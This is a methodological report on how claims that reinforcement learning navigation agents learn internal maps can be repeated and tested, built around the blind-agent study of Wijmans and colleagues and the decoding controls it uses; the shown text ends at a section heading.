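# Replicability of claims about internal maps and other emergent representations in reinforcement learning agents

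## What a map claim says and what it means to repeat it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act from reward, without being shown which actions are right. The agent receives a numerical reward as it acts in an environment, which is usually simulated. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Most agents today are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn inputs into outputs.

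Researchers have reported that agents trained only on reward learned to represent things they were not trained to represent, such as the floor plan of a building. Other networks developed activity patterns like those of grid cells in animal brains, but researchers had trained those networks directly to track their own position, so the patterns are not evidence of what reward alone produces. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, give two reasons to care whether agents form maps. First, networks with no mapping component navigate very well, and nobody knows quite how, which is a safety concern for anyone who wants to put them in a robot. Second, if animals and artificial networks develop maps independently, mapping may be a natural solution to navigation.

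The claim that "the agent has a map" is vague enough that two teams can set out to test it and end up testing different things. Whether anyone has replicated such a finding therefore depends on exactly what the original finding was.

### An agent, its memory and its training

In PointGoal navigation, an agent starts in a simulated house it has never been in and is given the coordinates of a goal, such as five metres north and two metres west. At each step it can move forward a short distance, turn slightly left, turn slightly right, or stop. It earns reward for moves that shorten the walking distance to the goal and a bonus for stopping there. Wijmans and colleagues used this task with agents that could sense only their own movement.

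A wall that the agent bumped into a hundred steps ago does not appear in what it senses now. To profit from the bump it needs a memory. A recurrent network has one in the form of its hidden state, a vector of numbers that it carries from each time step to the next. If o_t is the observation at step t and h_t the hidden state, the network computes

h_t = f(o_t, h_{t−1})

and chooses its action from h_t. The weights are part of f. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed, whereas the hidden state starts blank in every new house and changes as the agent walks. So if the agent has a floor plan of this particular house, the plan has to be in the hidden state. The weights can hold only what houses in general are like.

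Training starts from random weights, which a random number generator produces from a starting value called the seed. A training run is one complete training from one seed, and a checkpoint is the set of weights saved from it. A run with a different seed starts from different weights, collects different experience and produces a different network, even if the two agents navigate equally well. Runs can require a lot of computation. Wijmans and colleagues trained each of their agents for about two billion steps of experience, using 16 graphics processors.

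The hidden state of those agents has 3,072 numbers, and nobody can see a floor plan by looking at them. Researchers usually train a decoder, or probe, which is a separate model that predicts some fact from the hidden state while the agent stays frozen. For a floor plan, the decoder predicts an occupancy map, a grid that marks where an agent can and cannot walk. The researchers record hidden states in many houses, train the decoder on most of them and test it on the rest.

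A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the agent's behaviour depends on it. To test that, researchers have to alter the network or its hidden state. In an ablation, they remove or zero part of either one and see what the agent can no longer do. In an intervention, they write chosen content into the hidden state and check whether the agent behaves accordingly, for example by walking around a wall that is not there.

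### Five claims in one sentence

In its weakest sense, "the agent has a map" means that a decoder can recover the layout of a house from the agent's hidden state (decodability). A replication of this claim fails if the decoder predicts the layouts of houses outside its training set no better than a guess made without the hidden state. Such a guess can be fairly good because houses resemble one another. For example, a decoder trained on many corridors will predict a second wall parallel to the first. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder needed these regularities, as well as the agent's memory, to fill in places that the agent never visited.

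A further claim is that training put the layout in the network's hidden state. A recurrent network with random weights also mixes its past inputs into its hidden state, and a decoder may be able to recover a rough floor plan from that mixture. The claim therefore fails if the layout can be decoded as accurately from an untrained network led along the same path as from the trained one. A researcher has to specify beforehand which accuracy measure will decide this. When Wijmans and colleagues ran this comparison on an agent with a depth camera, the untrained network scored higher on one measure and the trained one on another, and they called the result mixed.

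Use is the claim that the layout in the hidden state affects where the agent goes. It fails if researchers delete the part of the hidden state that carries the layout and the agent navigates as well as before, or if they write in a different layout and the agent takes the same path. The deletion has to target the layout specifically, because an agent that loses its whole memory will get lost whether or not the memory contained a map. An agent may also depend on spatial information in a form that a given decoder cannot pick up, so a poor decoding score is weak evidence against use.

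The claim of recurrence is that new training runs produce the same representation. A new run counts against it if the new agent navigates as well as the original but its hidden state fails the test that the original passed. If the new agent never learns to navigate, the training has failed, and the run is not evidence against the map claim. How many contrary runs are needed to undermine the claim depends on how strong it was. Wijmans and colleagues describe their result in one place as an "existence proof", which requires only one agent with a map. Elsewhere they suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation, and a handful of agents that navigate well without maps would be evidence against that.

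Finally, generality is the claim that maps also appear in agents with a different architecture or different senses, and in other tasks, such as navigating a maze or a forest instead of a house. It fails if a different agent solves a task where a map would help but shows no sign of having one. This failure is the hardest to establish, because a defender of the claim can nearly always reply that the new agent had an easier way to solve the task and so did not need a map.

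Recurrence and generality both describe how widely a property holds, and that property can be decodability, learned origin or use. A report that "the map replicated in five new agents" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these properties the new agents were tested for. Decoding is by far the easiest test to repeat, so researchers could end up replicating decodability many times while the evidence for use still comes from one experiment.

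### Two meanings of "map"

The word "map" raises a separate problem. Wijmans and colleagues use it for a spatial representation of the environment that enables intelligent navigation behaviour such as taking shortcuts. This defines a map by what it makes possible and leaves open how the network stores it. An accurately decoded floor plan would not meet this definition on its own, because the representation must also help some agent navigate better. In their study, a second agent started with the first agent's final memory and took shorter paths than the first had. This result does not settle whether the first agent used its own memory in the same way.

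The older and stricter notion is the cognitive map, which the neuroscientist John O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel set out in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. In their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) describe a map as a set of place representations connected by rules that represent the distances and directions between the places. An animal can use it to work out where it is, locate things, and travel between places by any available route, including to places it cannot currently perceive. The map records positions in a framework that stays fixed while the animal moves. They illustrate this with two balls on a billiard table. The red ball is to the left of the blue one from one side of the table and to the right of it from the other, but neither has moved relative to the table.

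O'Keefe and Nadel contrasted the cognitive map with route strategies, which get an animal to its goal without a map. One kind is guidance, as in "go to the light". Another is orientation, which specifies the movement itself, as in "turn right 90° at the corner". They also linked the cognitive map to the hippocampus, where researchers had found neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular place.

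In an appendix, Wijmans and colleagues compare their findings with O'Keefe and Nadel's definition of a cognitive map. As they read it, the definition requires that an agent can reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it starts, and it implies place cells and grid cells. Their own agents receive their position relative to the start at every step, so they never need to work out where they are. The researchers accept that their findings do not fully meet this stricter definition. They are not entirely consistent, though, since they describe "cognitive maps" as a possible natural solution in their closing discussion.

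A result could replicate under one definition of a map and fail under the other. Suppose another team trains ten new agents and gives each one's memory to a second agent, which takes shortcuts in all ten cases. The team then puts the agents down at unannounced spots in the same houses, with the position sensor switched off, and every one of them gets lost. No unit in any of the networks responds to a particular place. The result replicates in all ten cases under the definition of Wijmans and colleagues, but none of the agents has a map under O'Keefe and Nadel's. A headline saying the finding had "failed to replicate" would still be wrong, because the original study never established a map in the stricter sense.

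Conversely, a team might find units in every new agent that respond to particular places, count this as a cognitive map, and never check whether those units help the agents navigate.

A subtler case is a memory that holds only the route the agent took, with the loops cut out. A second agent with this memory would reach the goal sooner, and a generous reader might call that a shortcut, but O'Keefe and Nadel would call it a route. Wijmans and colleagues address this possibility by measuring how far the second agent strays onto ground that the first never covered. A repeat of the study has to keep details like this to test the same claim.

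### Reproducibility and replicability

The terms for repeating studies are also used inconsistently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. A result is generalizable if it also holds in contexts or populations that differ from the original. The National Academies expect reproduced computations to agree almost bit for bit in many cases, but they treat replication as a matter of degree that may not yield a plain pass or fail. Under their definition, the original investigators can replicate their own work.

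Computer scientists for some years used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used "replicability" when another team obtained the result with the author's own artifacts, such as code and data, and "reproducibility" when the team had built everything itself. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces how this came to clash with the usage that the geophysicist Jon Claerbout had started in the early 1990s. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions, so that "Results Reproduced" now means a different team with the author's artifacts and "Results Replicated" means a different team with its own. Badges from before mid-May 2020 follow the old scheme, so a "replicated" badge on a paper from 2018 may mean only that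 another team ran the authors' code again.

Under the older scheme in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, the results of a repeat must agree with the original results within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and any differences should not change the paper's main claims. This rule is worth keeping under any terminology. For a map claim, a decoding score a few points below the published one would be within tolerance, but a score no better than an untrained network's would not.

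Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, instead kept the single term "reproducibility" and divided it into three kinds. As Plesser reports them, methods reproducibility means providing enough detail about procedures and data for others to repeat the procedures exactly; results reproducibility means getting the same results from an independent study that follows the original as closely as possible; and inferential reproducibility means drawing the same conclusions from a replication or a reanalysis. Inferential reproducibility is particularly useful for map claims, because two teams may agree on every decoding score and still disagree about whether the agent has a map if one team's idea of a map involves shortcuts and the other's involves place cells.

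Researchers do not use the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" consistently. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, for instance, defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of its replications, which is close to what the National Academies call replicability.

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as diagnostic evidence about a prior claim, so agreement has to raise confidence in the claim and disagreement has to lower it. They object to all definitions based on how similar the procedures are. Many so-called conceptual replications meet only the first requirement, because researchers count a success as support for the claim but attribute a failure to different conditions. Nosek and Errington call these studies generalizability tests, and they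 suggest that researchers ask themselves in advance whether a negative result would lower their confidence in the claim.

The depth-camera result shows why the advance commitment matters. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a map in the sighted agent. They conjectured that maps emerge only where the task has no "trivial" solution, and that blindness had made the task hard enough. They may well be right, but by Nosek and Errington's test the experiment with the sighted agent was not a replication of the blind one, because its failure did not count against the original claim.

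### Four ways of repeating a study

Four kinds of repeat differ in how much they reuse from the original study. Re-analysis repeats the analysis on the original checkpoint or recorded activations. Retraining uses the original code to train new agents and then analyses those. Reimplementation rebuilds both the agent and the analysis from the description in the paper. Conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different agent, task or method. The table matches these four kinds to the terms above based on the terms' definitions, which neither body wrote with agents in mind.

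| Way of repeating | Taken from the original | New | National Academies' term | ACM term since 2020 (different team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Trained network or its recorded activity | At most the analysis | Reproducibility, if the analysis code is the same | Results Reproduced |
| Retraining | Code | Seeds, and so the networks | Replicability | Results Reproduced |
| Reimplementation | Written description | Code and networks | Replicability | Results Replicated |
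| Conceptual replication | The claim | Agent, task or method | Replicability or generalizability | No clear equivalent |

Even after the swap, the two vocabularies classify retraining differently. The National Academies call it replication because new networks are new data, while the ACM calls it reproduction because it uses the original code. This report therefore uses plainer names.

Re-analysis can expose mistakes in the analysis, such as a scoring bug, houses that appear in both the decoder's training and test sets, or a conclusion that holds on one accuracy measure but not another. It takes little compute because nobody has to train an agent. It cannot show whether the agent was a fluke, because it uses the same agent.

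Retraining agents with new seeds tends to reveal whether the original result came from an unusual seed or from reporting the best of several agents. But any error in the shared code will carry over to the new runs. For example, if a bug in the simulator leaked the positions of walls into the agent's input, every new agent would have an excellent map, and the finding would look more solid with each run.

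A reimplementation removes that shared cause, at least if the new team does not copy the bug along with the method. It also reveals easily overlooked choices that the result depends on. For example, Wijmans and colleagues feed their agent an extra signal that indicates when it is close to the goal, because without it the agent did not learn to stop reliably. They mention this in the appendix, so someone who rebuilt the agent from the main text alone could end up with a poor navigator and blame the original finding. When a reimplementation fails, the fault could always lie in either the finding or the description, and often the only way to tell is to check the original code. Reimplementation is most informative when the team is independent, meaning that nobody on it took part in the original study, because people who did will fill gaps in the description from memory without noticing.

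Conceptual replication can show that a finding depends on something all the closer replications share. Wijmans and colleagues' agents all moved on the floors of scanned real houses, and the researchers say it is unclear how the results carry over to a drone in a large forest. Retraining agents in the same houses would not answer that question. But when a conceptual replication fails, the failure is harder to interpret. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, whose experiment on frog hearts indicated that nerves signal by chemical means. He and others later failed to repeat it, until it emerged that the season mattered. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the effect is far harder to demonstrate in summer frogs. Nobody has yet worked out which conditions matter in this way for maps in agents, and until someone does, Nosek and Errington's advice is to stay close to the original procedure.

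## An experiment with navigation agents that cannot see

The blind-agent study tests decodability, learned origin and use in separate experiments, so it shows how the evidence for each claim differs. The finding goes back to Wijmans's doctoral dissertation, *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation* (2022), which reported that the memory of agents trained to navigate enabled shortcuts and contained a map that a decoder could recover. The paper that Wijmans and colleagues presented at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations won one of its four outstanding paper awards. In Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023), Wijmans recalls that when he first saw the results, he thought the experimental design must contain a mistake.

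The researchers made the agents blind to rule out other explanations. A sighted agent can head for a doorway it can see, and an animal can steer by landmarks, stars or smells. A blind agent in an unfamiliar house detects a wall only by walking into it. The network also had no map-like component, and nobody trained it to produce a map.

### What the agents sense

Wijmans and colleagues describe the agents' only sense as egomotion, which is a sense of one's own movement: how far the agent moved and turned since the last step. But the network does not receive these small movements one by one. The system adds them up first, so at every step the network receives the agent's position and heading relative to its starting point. The goal's coordinates are in the same frame:

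o_t = (x_g, y_g, z_g, x_t, y_t, z_t, θ_t)

The first three numbers are the goal's position, the next three are the agent's own position, and θ_t is its heading. The network also receives its previous action. These readings contain no error, and the movements are exact. A forward step covers 0.25 metres unless something is in the way, and a turn is always 10 degrees.

So the agent can always calculate the direction and straight-line distance to the goal. It lacks only the layout of the house, which it has to learn on the way. Georgia Tech's summary, in which the agent's only sense is "the ability to know how far it has moved", makes the task sound harder than it was. In a replication, agents that received only the raw movements would also have to learn to keep track of their position, so their failure would be weak evidence against the original finding.

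The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network designed to hold information over many steps. Each of its three layers carries two vectors of 512 numbers from step to step, and these 3,072 numbers make up the hidden state.

### Training and testing

The agents trained in 483 simulated houses, 411 from a collection of scanned buildings called Gibson and 72 from another called Matterport3D. For every ordinary step the reward was

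r_t = d_t − d_{t+1} − 0.001

where d_t is the walking distance to the goal at step t. Stopping within 0.2 metres of the goal earned 2.5. Walking away from the goal costs as much as walking back earns, so a detour of 100 steps costs only about 0.1 directly. Most of the pressure to be quick comes from discounting, because the training algorithm values a reward 1% less for every step the agent has to wait for it.

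That algorithm was DD-PPO, which spreads reinforcement learning over many processors. Each of the 16 graphics processors ran 16 copies of the agent, which walked through different houses for 256 steps each. The algorithm then adjusted the weights using all 65,536 steps of experience and repeated the cycle. Two billion steps amount to about 30,000 cycles.

The test used 18 Matterport3D houses the agents had never trained in, with 56 episodes in each, or 1,008 in total. The goals were between 1.2 and 30 metres away. In every episode the shortest path was at least 1.1 times the straight-line distance, so no agent could succeed by walking straight ahead. Agents had at most 2,000 steps per episode.

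The researchers report the share of successful episodes and a score called SPL, success weighted by path length. For one episode it is

SPL = S · d / max(d, l)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest path and l the length of the agent's path (the paper's appendix prints "min" for "max", which would give nearly every success a perfect score). An agent that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, or 50 on the percentage scale that the researchers use.

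The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9. Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a "Bug" algorithm, a hand-written rule that heads straight for the goal and, on hitting a wall, follows it until the way is clear. The algorithm has to choose whether to follow the wall to the left or to the right, and their version had an oracle that always picked the better side. It reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46. The trained agents therefore took more direct routes than wall-following does even with the best choice of side. They could have done this without a map of the particular house, by learning in training what houses are usually like.

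The agents often follow walls, even though they are rewarded more for going straight. The researchers suspected that this is a sensible way to move through an unfamiliar house that the agent cannot see. To check, they trained agents in a single house each, using three houses in all, and kept the coordinates the same across episodes. Those agents did not follow walls. They took almost perfect shortest paths (an SPL of 99) but failed completely in any other house, because they had memorised the training house in their weights. This shows why the main test had to use new houses. In a familiar house, an agent can behave exactly as if it had a map in its memory even when its hidden state contains none.

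### Detecting collisions

A blind agent can only build a map if it registers its collisions. These agents have no sense of touch, but they can infer a collision when a forward step moves them less than it should. To test whether the hidden state records collisions, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the state's 3,072 numbers, to detect from the hidden state just after an action whether that action had led to a collision. In houses outside its training set, the classifier was right 98% of the time.

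They then retrained the classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and kept only the ten units with the largest weights. The classifier reached 96% accuracy with those ten alone. When the researchers plotted these units' activity in two dimensions, it fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward steps without a collision, and two for turns. They call the units "collision-detection neurons".

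This is evidence of decodability, but the classifier decodes an event rather than a layout. The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because it is compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A decoder that always answered "no collision" would beat 50% if the agents walk freely more often than they bump into things. A comparison with an untrained network would have been more informative, since the network receives all the clues (the last two positions and the last action) through its inputs. Ten units are enough for the classifier, but the agent may rely on others. Testing this would require switching off the ten units and observing how the agent walks.

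### How far back the memory reaches

Wijmans and colleagues measured how much of the past the agents use by limiting their memory to the last k observations. At every step, the researchers cleared the hidden state and rebuilt it from only those observations. With k = 1, the agents almost always failed, even though they received their own position and the goal's. An agent with one observation cannot detect a collision, because it would need to compare two positions. Performance rose with k up to about 1,000 steps, over which the agents travelled 89 metres on average.

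The figure of 1,000 is only a rough guide to the memory's length. The limit makes no difference in episodes shorter than k steps, so the point where performance levels off depends partly on how long the episodes are. The researchers also point out that an agent with a shortened memory is in the position of one that started from a different place k steps ago, and such an agent might never have made the same moves. They therefore trained new agents under a fixed limit from the beginning. These did better than the original agents under the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

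Of the five claims, this experiment comes closest to supporting the one about use, that the agents rely on a remembered layout, because removing information from their memory makes them worse at their task. But it removes everything older than k steps, not just the layout, so it shows only that the agents need some information from more than k steps ago.

### Moving one agent's memory into another

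The central experiment takes its inspiration from a study of chimpanzees by the psychologist Emil Menzel. A person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When it was free to collect the food, it took shorter routes than the one along which the person had carried it. In the version for artificial agents:

1. The first agent starts at a point S with a blank hidden state and walks to its goal T.
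2. The researchers copy its final hidden state into a second agent.
3. They place the second agent at S, facing the direction in which the first agent was facing when it arrived at T.
4. The second agent walks to T.

In a variant, the second agent starts at T and has to walk back to S.

The second agent has the same senses and type of network as the first, but its own weights. It trains with the same algorithm in the same houses, but starts each episode with a memory left by the first agent, which it must learn to read. Training the second agent never changes the first, so the first gets no reward for leaving a useful memory. The tests are again in new houses, so any head start must come from the inherited memory.

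The second agent's SPL was 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. The researchers comment that a blind agent's memories are as valuable as vision, because the best sighted agent they knew of scored about as high. This comparison overstates the value of the memories, because the sighted agent entered a house that no agent had explored for it, whereas the second agent came after one that had already found the way.

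Two controls show how much of the improvement comes from the memory. In one, the second agent starts with a blank hidden state. In the other, it receives the hidden state of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's path. The two controls did equally well. With the trained agent's memory, the second agent scored 13 points higher on SPL and 4 points higher on success than in either control, so the controls' SPL was about 72.

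| Navigator | Hidden state at the start | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, all episodes | Blank | 62.9 |
| First agent, only the episodes it completed | Blank | about 66 |
| Second agent | Blank | about 72 |
| Second agent | From an untrained network | about 72 |
| Second agent | From the trained agent | 85.0 |

The gain from the memory is therefore 13 points, not 22. Wijmans and colleagues write that the two agents differ only in their initial hidden state, but a second agent that starts with a blank state still beats the first by about 9 points, so something else must differ. According to their appendix, if the first agent never reaches T, it has no finished memory to pass on, and the episode is dropped from the second agent's results. The first agent's average counts those failures as zeros. Dividing 62.9 by the success rate of 0.951 gives about 66 for the episodes it completed, which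 accounts for about 3 of the 9 points.

The starting direction might explain some of the other 6 points. An agent that arrives at T facing south probably came from the north, which reveals a little about the layout around the goal. The researchers consider the direction uninformative about which way to set off from S, although they say it helps on the way back, when the second agent can turn around. Training may also contribute, since the second agent practises only on trips that the first one completed. Nobody has separated these effects, but they apply equally to both controls, so the 13 points are a fair comparison.

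Anyone repeating the experiment should train a separate second agent for each control. A second agent that has learned to depend on an inherited memory would probably do badly with a blank one for that reason alone, which would make the inherited memory look more useful than it is.

The control with the untrained network is the study's best evidence that the representation is learned. The untrained network followed the same path and received the same inputs, but a second agent got nothing useful from the untrained network's hidden state. Training must have changed what information the hidden state keeps, or at least put that information in a form another network can learn to use. The evidence on recurrence is more limited, since it comes from five pairs of agents.

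As evidence that the first agent uses the spatial information in its memory, the transplant is less direct than it first appears, because the second agent was itself trained to exploit that memory. In effect, the second agent is another decoder, trained by reward to produce steps instead of a floor plan.

### A map or a tidied route

The second agent did equally well in both directions, within the margin of error. This suggests that the inherited memory is not a list of moves (forward, forward, left), which would be of little help on the way back. But a remembered route would also work in both directions. To tell a route from a map, one has to look at where the second agent walks.

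The researchers first marked detours by hand in 216 episodes, defining a detour as a part of the path that roughly forms a loop. The first agent made at least one detour in 62% of the episodes, and detours averaged 101 steps, or about 8 metres. To measure how far the second agent left these detours out, the researchers calculated the average distance from each point on the first agent's path to the nearest point on the second agent's path. They then subtracted the same average taken in the other direction. The difference is large if the first agent went into a dead end and the second did not. It was 0.52 metres when the second agent had the trained agent's memory, compared with 0.21 metres with a blank memory and 0.23 metres with an untrained network's memory. The second agent is faster largely because it skips the detours.

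The second agent could take shortcuts without a map if its memory held the first agent's route with the loops cut out. Wijmans and colleagues found signs of this. They trained decoders to tell from the hidden state where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the decoders were off by 1.0 metre on average, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the hidden state from an unrelated walk. Positions on detours were harder to recover than others. The researchers conclude that the agents "forget" their detours and keep only what matters for reaching the goal, which they say partly explains why the second agent takes shortcuts.

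The measure behind this result may exaggerate the forgetting. It divides the error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions, so the same error in metres counts for more when the agent has doubled back and is close to where it was before. But a different decoder, which marks every place the agent has visited and does not have this problem, was also less confident about the detour in the example the researchers show.

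If the forgetting is real, it counts against the stronger reading of "map". A good map would include the dead end, because knowing about it would help an agent find a new goal in the same house. The researchers present the forgetting as a sign that the agents' maps depend on the task, but an agent that remembered only a route with the detours removed would show much the same forgetting.

The second agent also walks where the first never went, which is better evidence for a map. The researchers measured this in the episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average. The second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path on the way from S to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back. The researchers interpret these departures as inferences about unexplored space, as when the second agent crosses a room diagonally after the first has walked along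 two of its walls.

But 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step. The researchers compare it with zero, the value for an agent that retraces the path exactly, but a second agent with a blank memory would also score above zero. An agent could also cut across a room without any record of the room's floor, if it remembered two places on the route and had learned in training that the space between them is usually free. So the straying is evidence against a memory that can only replay the old path, but it is weak evidence that the hidden state contains the layout of places the first agent did not visit.

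In a harder version of the transplant, the researchers switched off the second agent's position and heading readings, so it had to navigate using only the inherited memory and its own previous actions. It often succeeded on trips of up to 5 metres. The way back was easier, because turning around and walking forward alone brings the agent closer to its goal. The memory therefore contains enough to guide short trips without outside information. The second agent always started at one end of the first agent's trip, so the experiment does not test whether an agent could work out its position after being placed somewhere without being told where.

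### Decoding the floor plan

In the study's most direct test of decodability, a decoder turned the 3,072 numbers of the agent's hidden state into a map of the house, a 96 by 96 grid with each cell marked as walkable or not. Wijmans and colleagues trained the decoder on hidden states from 30 moments of each walk and tested it on the final hidden state of each of 5,000 walks, in houses that were new to both agent and decoder. The decoder only had to map places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path.

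They scored the drawings by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of cells that belong to a class in both the drawing and the real environment, divided by the number that belong to it in at least one of them. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained control. If the drawn and true areas are the same size, an IoU of 32.5% means that about half of each overlaps the other, and 12.5% means that a little over a fifth does. The researchers call the maps "surprisingly detailed", which is generous for that average, and one drawing they show is badly wrong. Still, the trained network scored much higher than the untrained one, which is evidence that the map can be decoded and that it was learned, but not that the agent uses it.

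Some of that difference could again come from the agent remembering its route. Every place where the agent has stood is walkable, so a decoder that recovered the path and drew a corridor around it would get part of the floor plan right. If training makes the hidden state a better record of the path, the score will rise even if the hidden state contains no more information about walls. A useful control would be a decoder that receives only the true path. If it drew the house as well as the original decoder did, this experiment would provide much less support for the claim that the agent has an internal map.

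### What the researchers leave open

Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge several limits besides the mixed result with the sighted agent, and most of them concern generality. Their agents' movements had no random error, which is a serious simplification for robots and for animals that track their position by adding up their own steps. All the agents used an LSTM for memory, so agents with a different kind of memory might behave differently. Each agent also spent only one short episode in a house before the researchers wiped its hidden state, whereas an animal may live in the same place for years and has reason to remember its dead ends.

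They also do not fully explain the mechanism that builds the agents' maps, or what else the hidden state stores. A full explanation would identify the units that hold the layout and show how a collision changes them and how the network uses them to choose the next step. Identifying the ten collision units is a first step toward explaining how the network handles its input. The researchers leave for future work the question of whether the agents have anything like grid cells.

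A team repeating the study can check whether its agents reach similar scores for navigation, transplant and decoding, but not whether they store the layout in the same way, because nobody knows how the original agents store it.

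## What decoding a map from memory shows

A decoded floor plan reflects both the agent and the decoder. The score that Wijmans and colleagues report for their blind agents depends on what the agents' memories contain, and also on the decoder's size, its training data and the comparison the researchers chose. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose the last three again.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of decoding in language research, writes the score as

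PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

Here f is the network under study, g is the decoder, D_O is the data used to train f, and D_P is the data used to train and test g. For a map claim, f is the agent, D_O is the set of houses it trained in, and D_P is a set of recorded hidden states, each paired with its floor plan. Using a different decoder or a different set of walks can change the score even if the agent stays the same.

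### Training and testing a decoder

The simulator supplies the true floor plan for each recorded hidden state. The decoder starts with random weights and turns each hidden state into a drawing of the house. A training algorithm then adjusts the decoder to reduce the error between the drawing and the true plan. The agent gets no feedback from this training, so it cannot learn to make its memory easier to decode.

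The decoder of Wijmans and colleagues compresses the 3,072 numbers of the hidden state to 512, expands these to 4,608, and arranges them as 128 coarse grids of 6 by 6 cells. It then doubles the resolution four times to reach 96 by 96. For each cell it outputs one score for "walkable" and one for "not walkable". The two kinds of cell are not equally common, so the researchers weighted errors on non-walkable cells three times as heavily as errors on walkable ones. They used validation data both to decide when to stop training and for the final test. If both uses involved the same houses, the reported scores are slightly too high for both the trained agent and the untrained control.

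### Information the agent may not use

A high decoding score shows that the hidden state contains the layout, but not that the agent uses it, because the decoder plays no part in choosing the agent's actions. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method and describes two studies of language networks that reached opposite conclusions about whether a network uses the information that can be decoded from it. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a decoder to adjust a network's hidden states, and the network then did better on sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased grammatical properties from a network's internal states and found that erasing an easily decoded property did not necessarily hurt the network's performance much.

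A network may even store information that was never useful to it during training. Belinkov reports that Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained language networks on data in which some property had the same value in every example, and decoders could still learn to predict that property from the networks' internal states. In an equivalent test for navigation, researchers would train an agent only in empty halls, then lead it through ordinary houses and try to decode their layouts from its hidden state. If the decoded layouts were as accurate as those from a normally trained agent, learning to get around walls could not be why the hidden state contains the layout.

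### What untrained networks can do

Wijmans and colleagues also led an untrained network along the same path, to test whether the network's construction alone would preserve the layout. Untrained networks can do surprisingly well on such tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead fish responding to photographs of people, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

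The paper repeats several decoding experiments with 100 randomly re-initialised copies of the network as controls. In one experiment, decoders predicted whether a film review was positive from the internal state of BERT, a language model. They did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results at each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for the random copies.

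In an experiment closer to maps, decoders predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal state as it processed their names. The word vectors that enter the model's first layer already gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did better than the random layers, so there was still evidence of learned spatial structure, but it was much weaker than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

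The paper's test for a decoding result is simple. Researchers run the same analysis on B untrained networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With a single untrained network, p cannot be lower than 0.5, while with 20 it can reach 0.048. Wijmans and colleagues report a p-value of at most 0.00001 for their blind agents. Their test compares paired scores, and a value that small is impossible with only a handful of pairs, so the pairs must be walks, not networks. The result makes it very unlikely that the trained agent won because of a lucky choice of walks, but it does not measure how much the score varies between sets of random weights. This omission hardly matters for the blind agents, because the trained agent led by 20 points, but it could matter a lot for a lead of two or three.

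An untrained LSTM is also a weak baseline. With typical starting weights, it loses roughly half of its stored content at every step, so it retains little about a wall the agent met twenty steps ago. Better decoding from the trained network shows that training improved its memory, but that memory could be of the route rather than the layout. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls, including partly trained checkpoints and networks with only some of their layers randomised. A harder test of a map claim would be a comparison with a checkpoint that has learned to retain the agent's past positions but still navigates badly.

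### Decoding from the inputs, or from the wrong walk

A decoder may work out the answer itself from information in the agent's raw input. To check this, researchers train a second decoder on that input alone. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. Decoders that were given only the puzzle did far worse than those that were given the agent's internal state.

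For a blind agent, one step's input is too weak a baseline, since it consists of a few coordinates and doesn't include the walls. A fair baseline would give the decoder the whole sequence of positions and actions. The network computes its hidden state from that sequence, so the hidden state cannot contain more information about this particular house, and an ideal decoder would do at least as well with the sequence. The useful comparison is therefore how large a decoder each input requires. If a small decoder can draw the house from the hidden state but only a much larger one can draw it from the sequence, the agent's network has already done some of the computation needed to produce the map.

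In a shuffled control, researchers pair each floor plan with the hidden state from an unrelated walk, so the decoder can learn only what floor plans are usually like. Wijmans and colleagues used this control for their decoders of past and future positions. Using it for floor plans would show how much of the 32.5% IoU comes from the resemblance between houses. It could not show whether training produced the remaining information, because an untrained network's hidden states also depend on the walk.

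### Control tasks and selectivity

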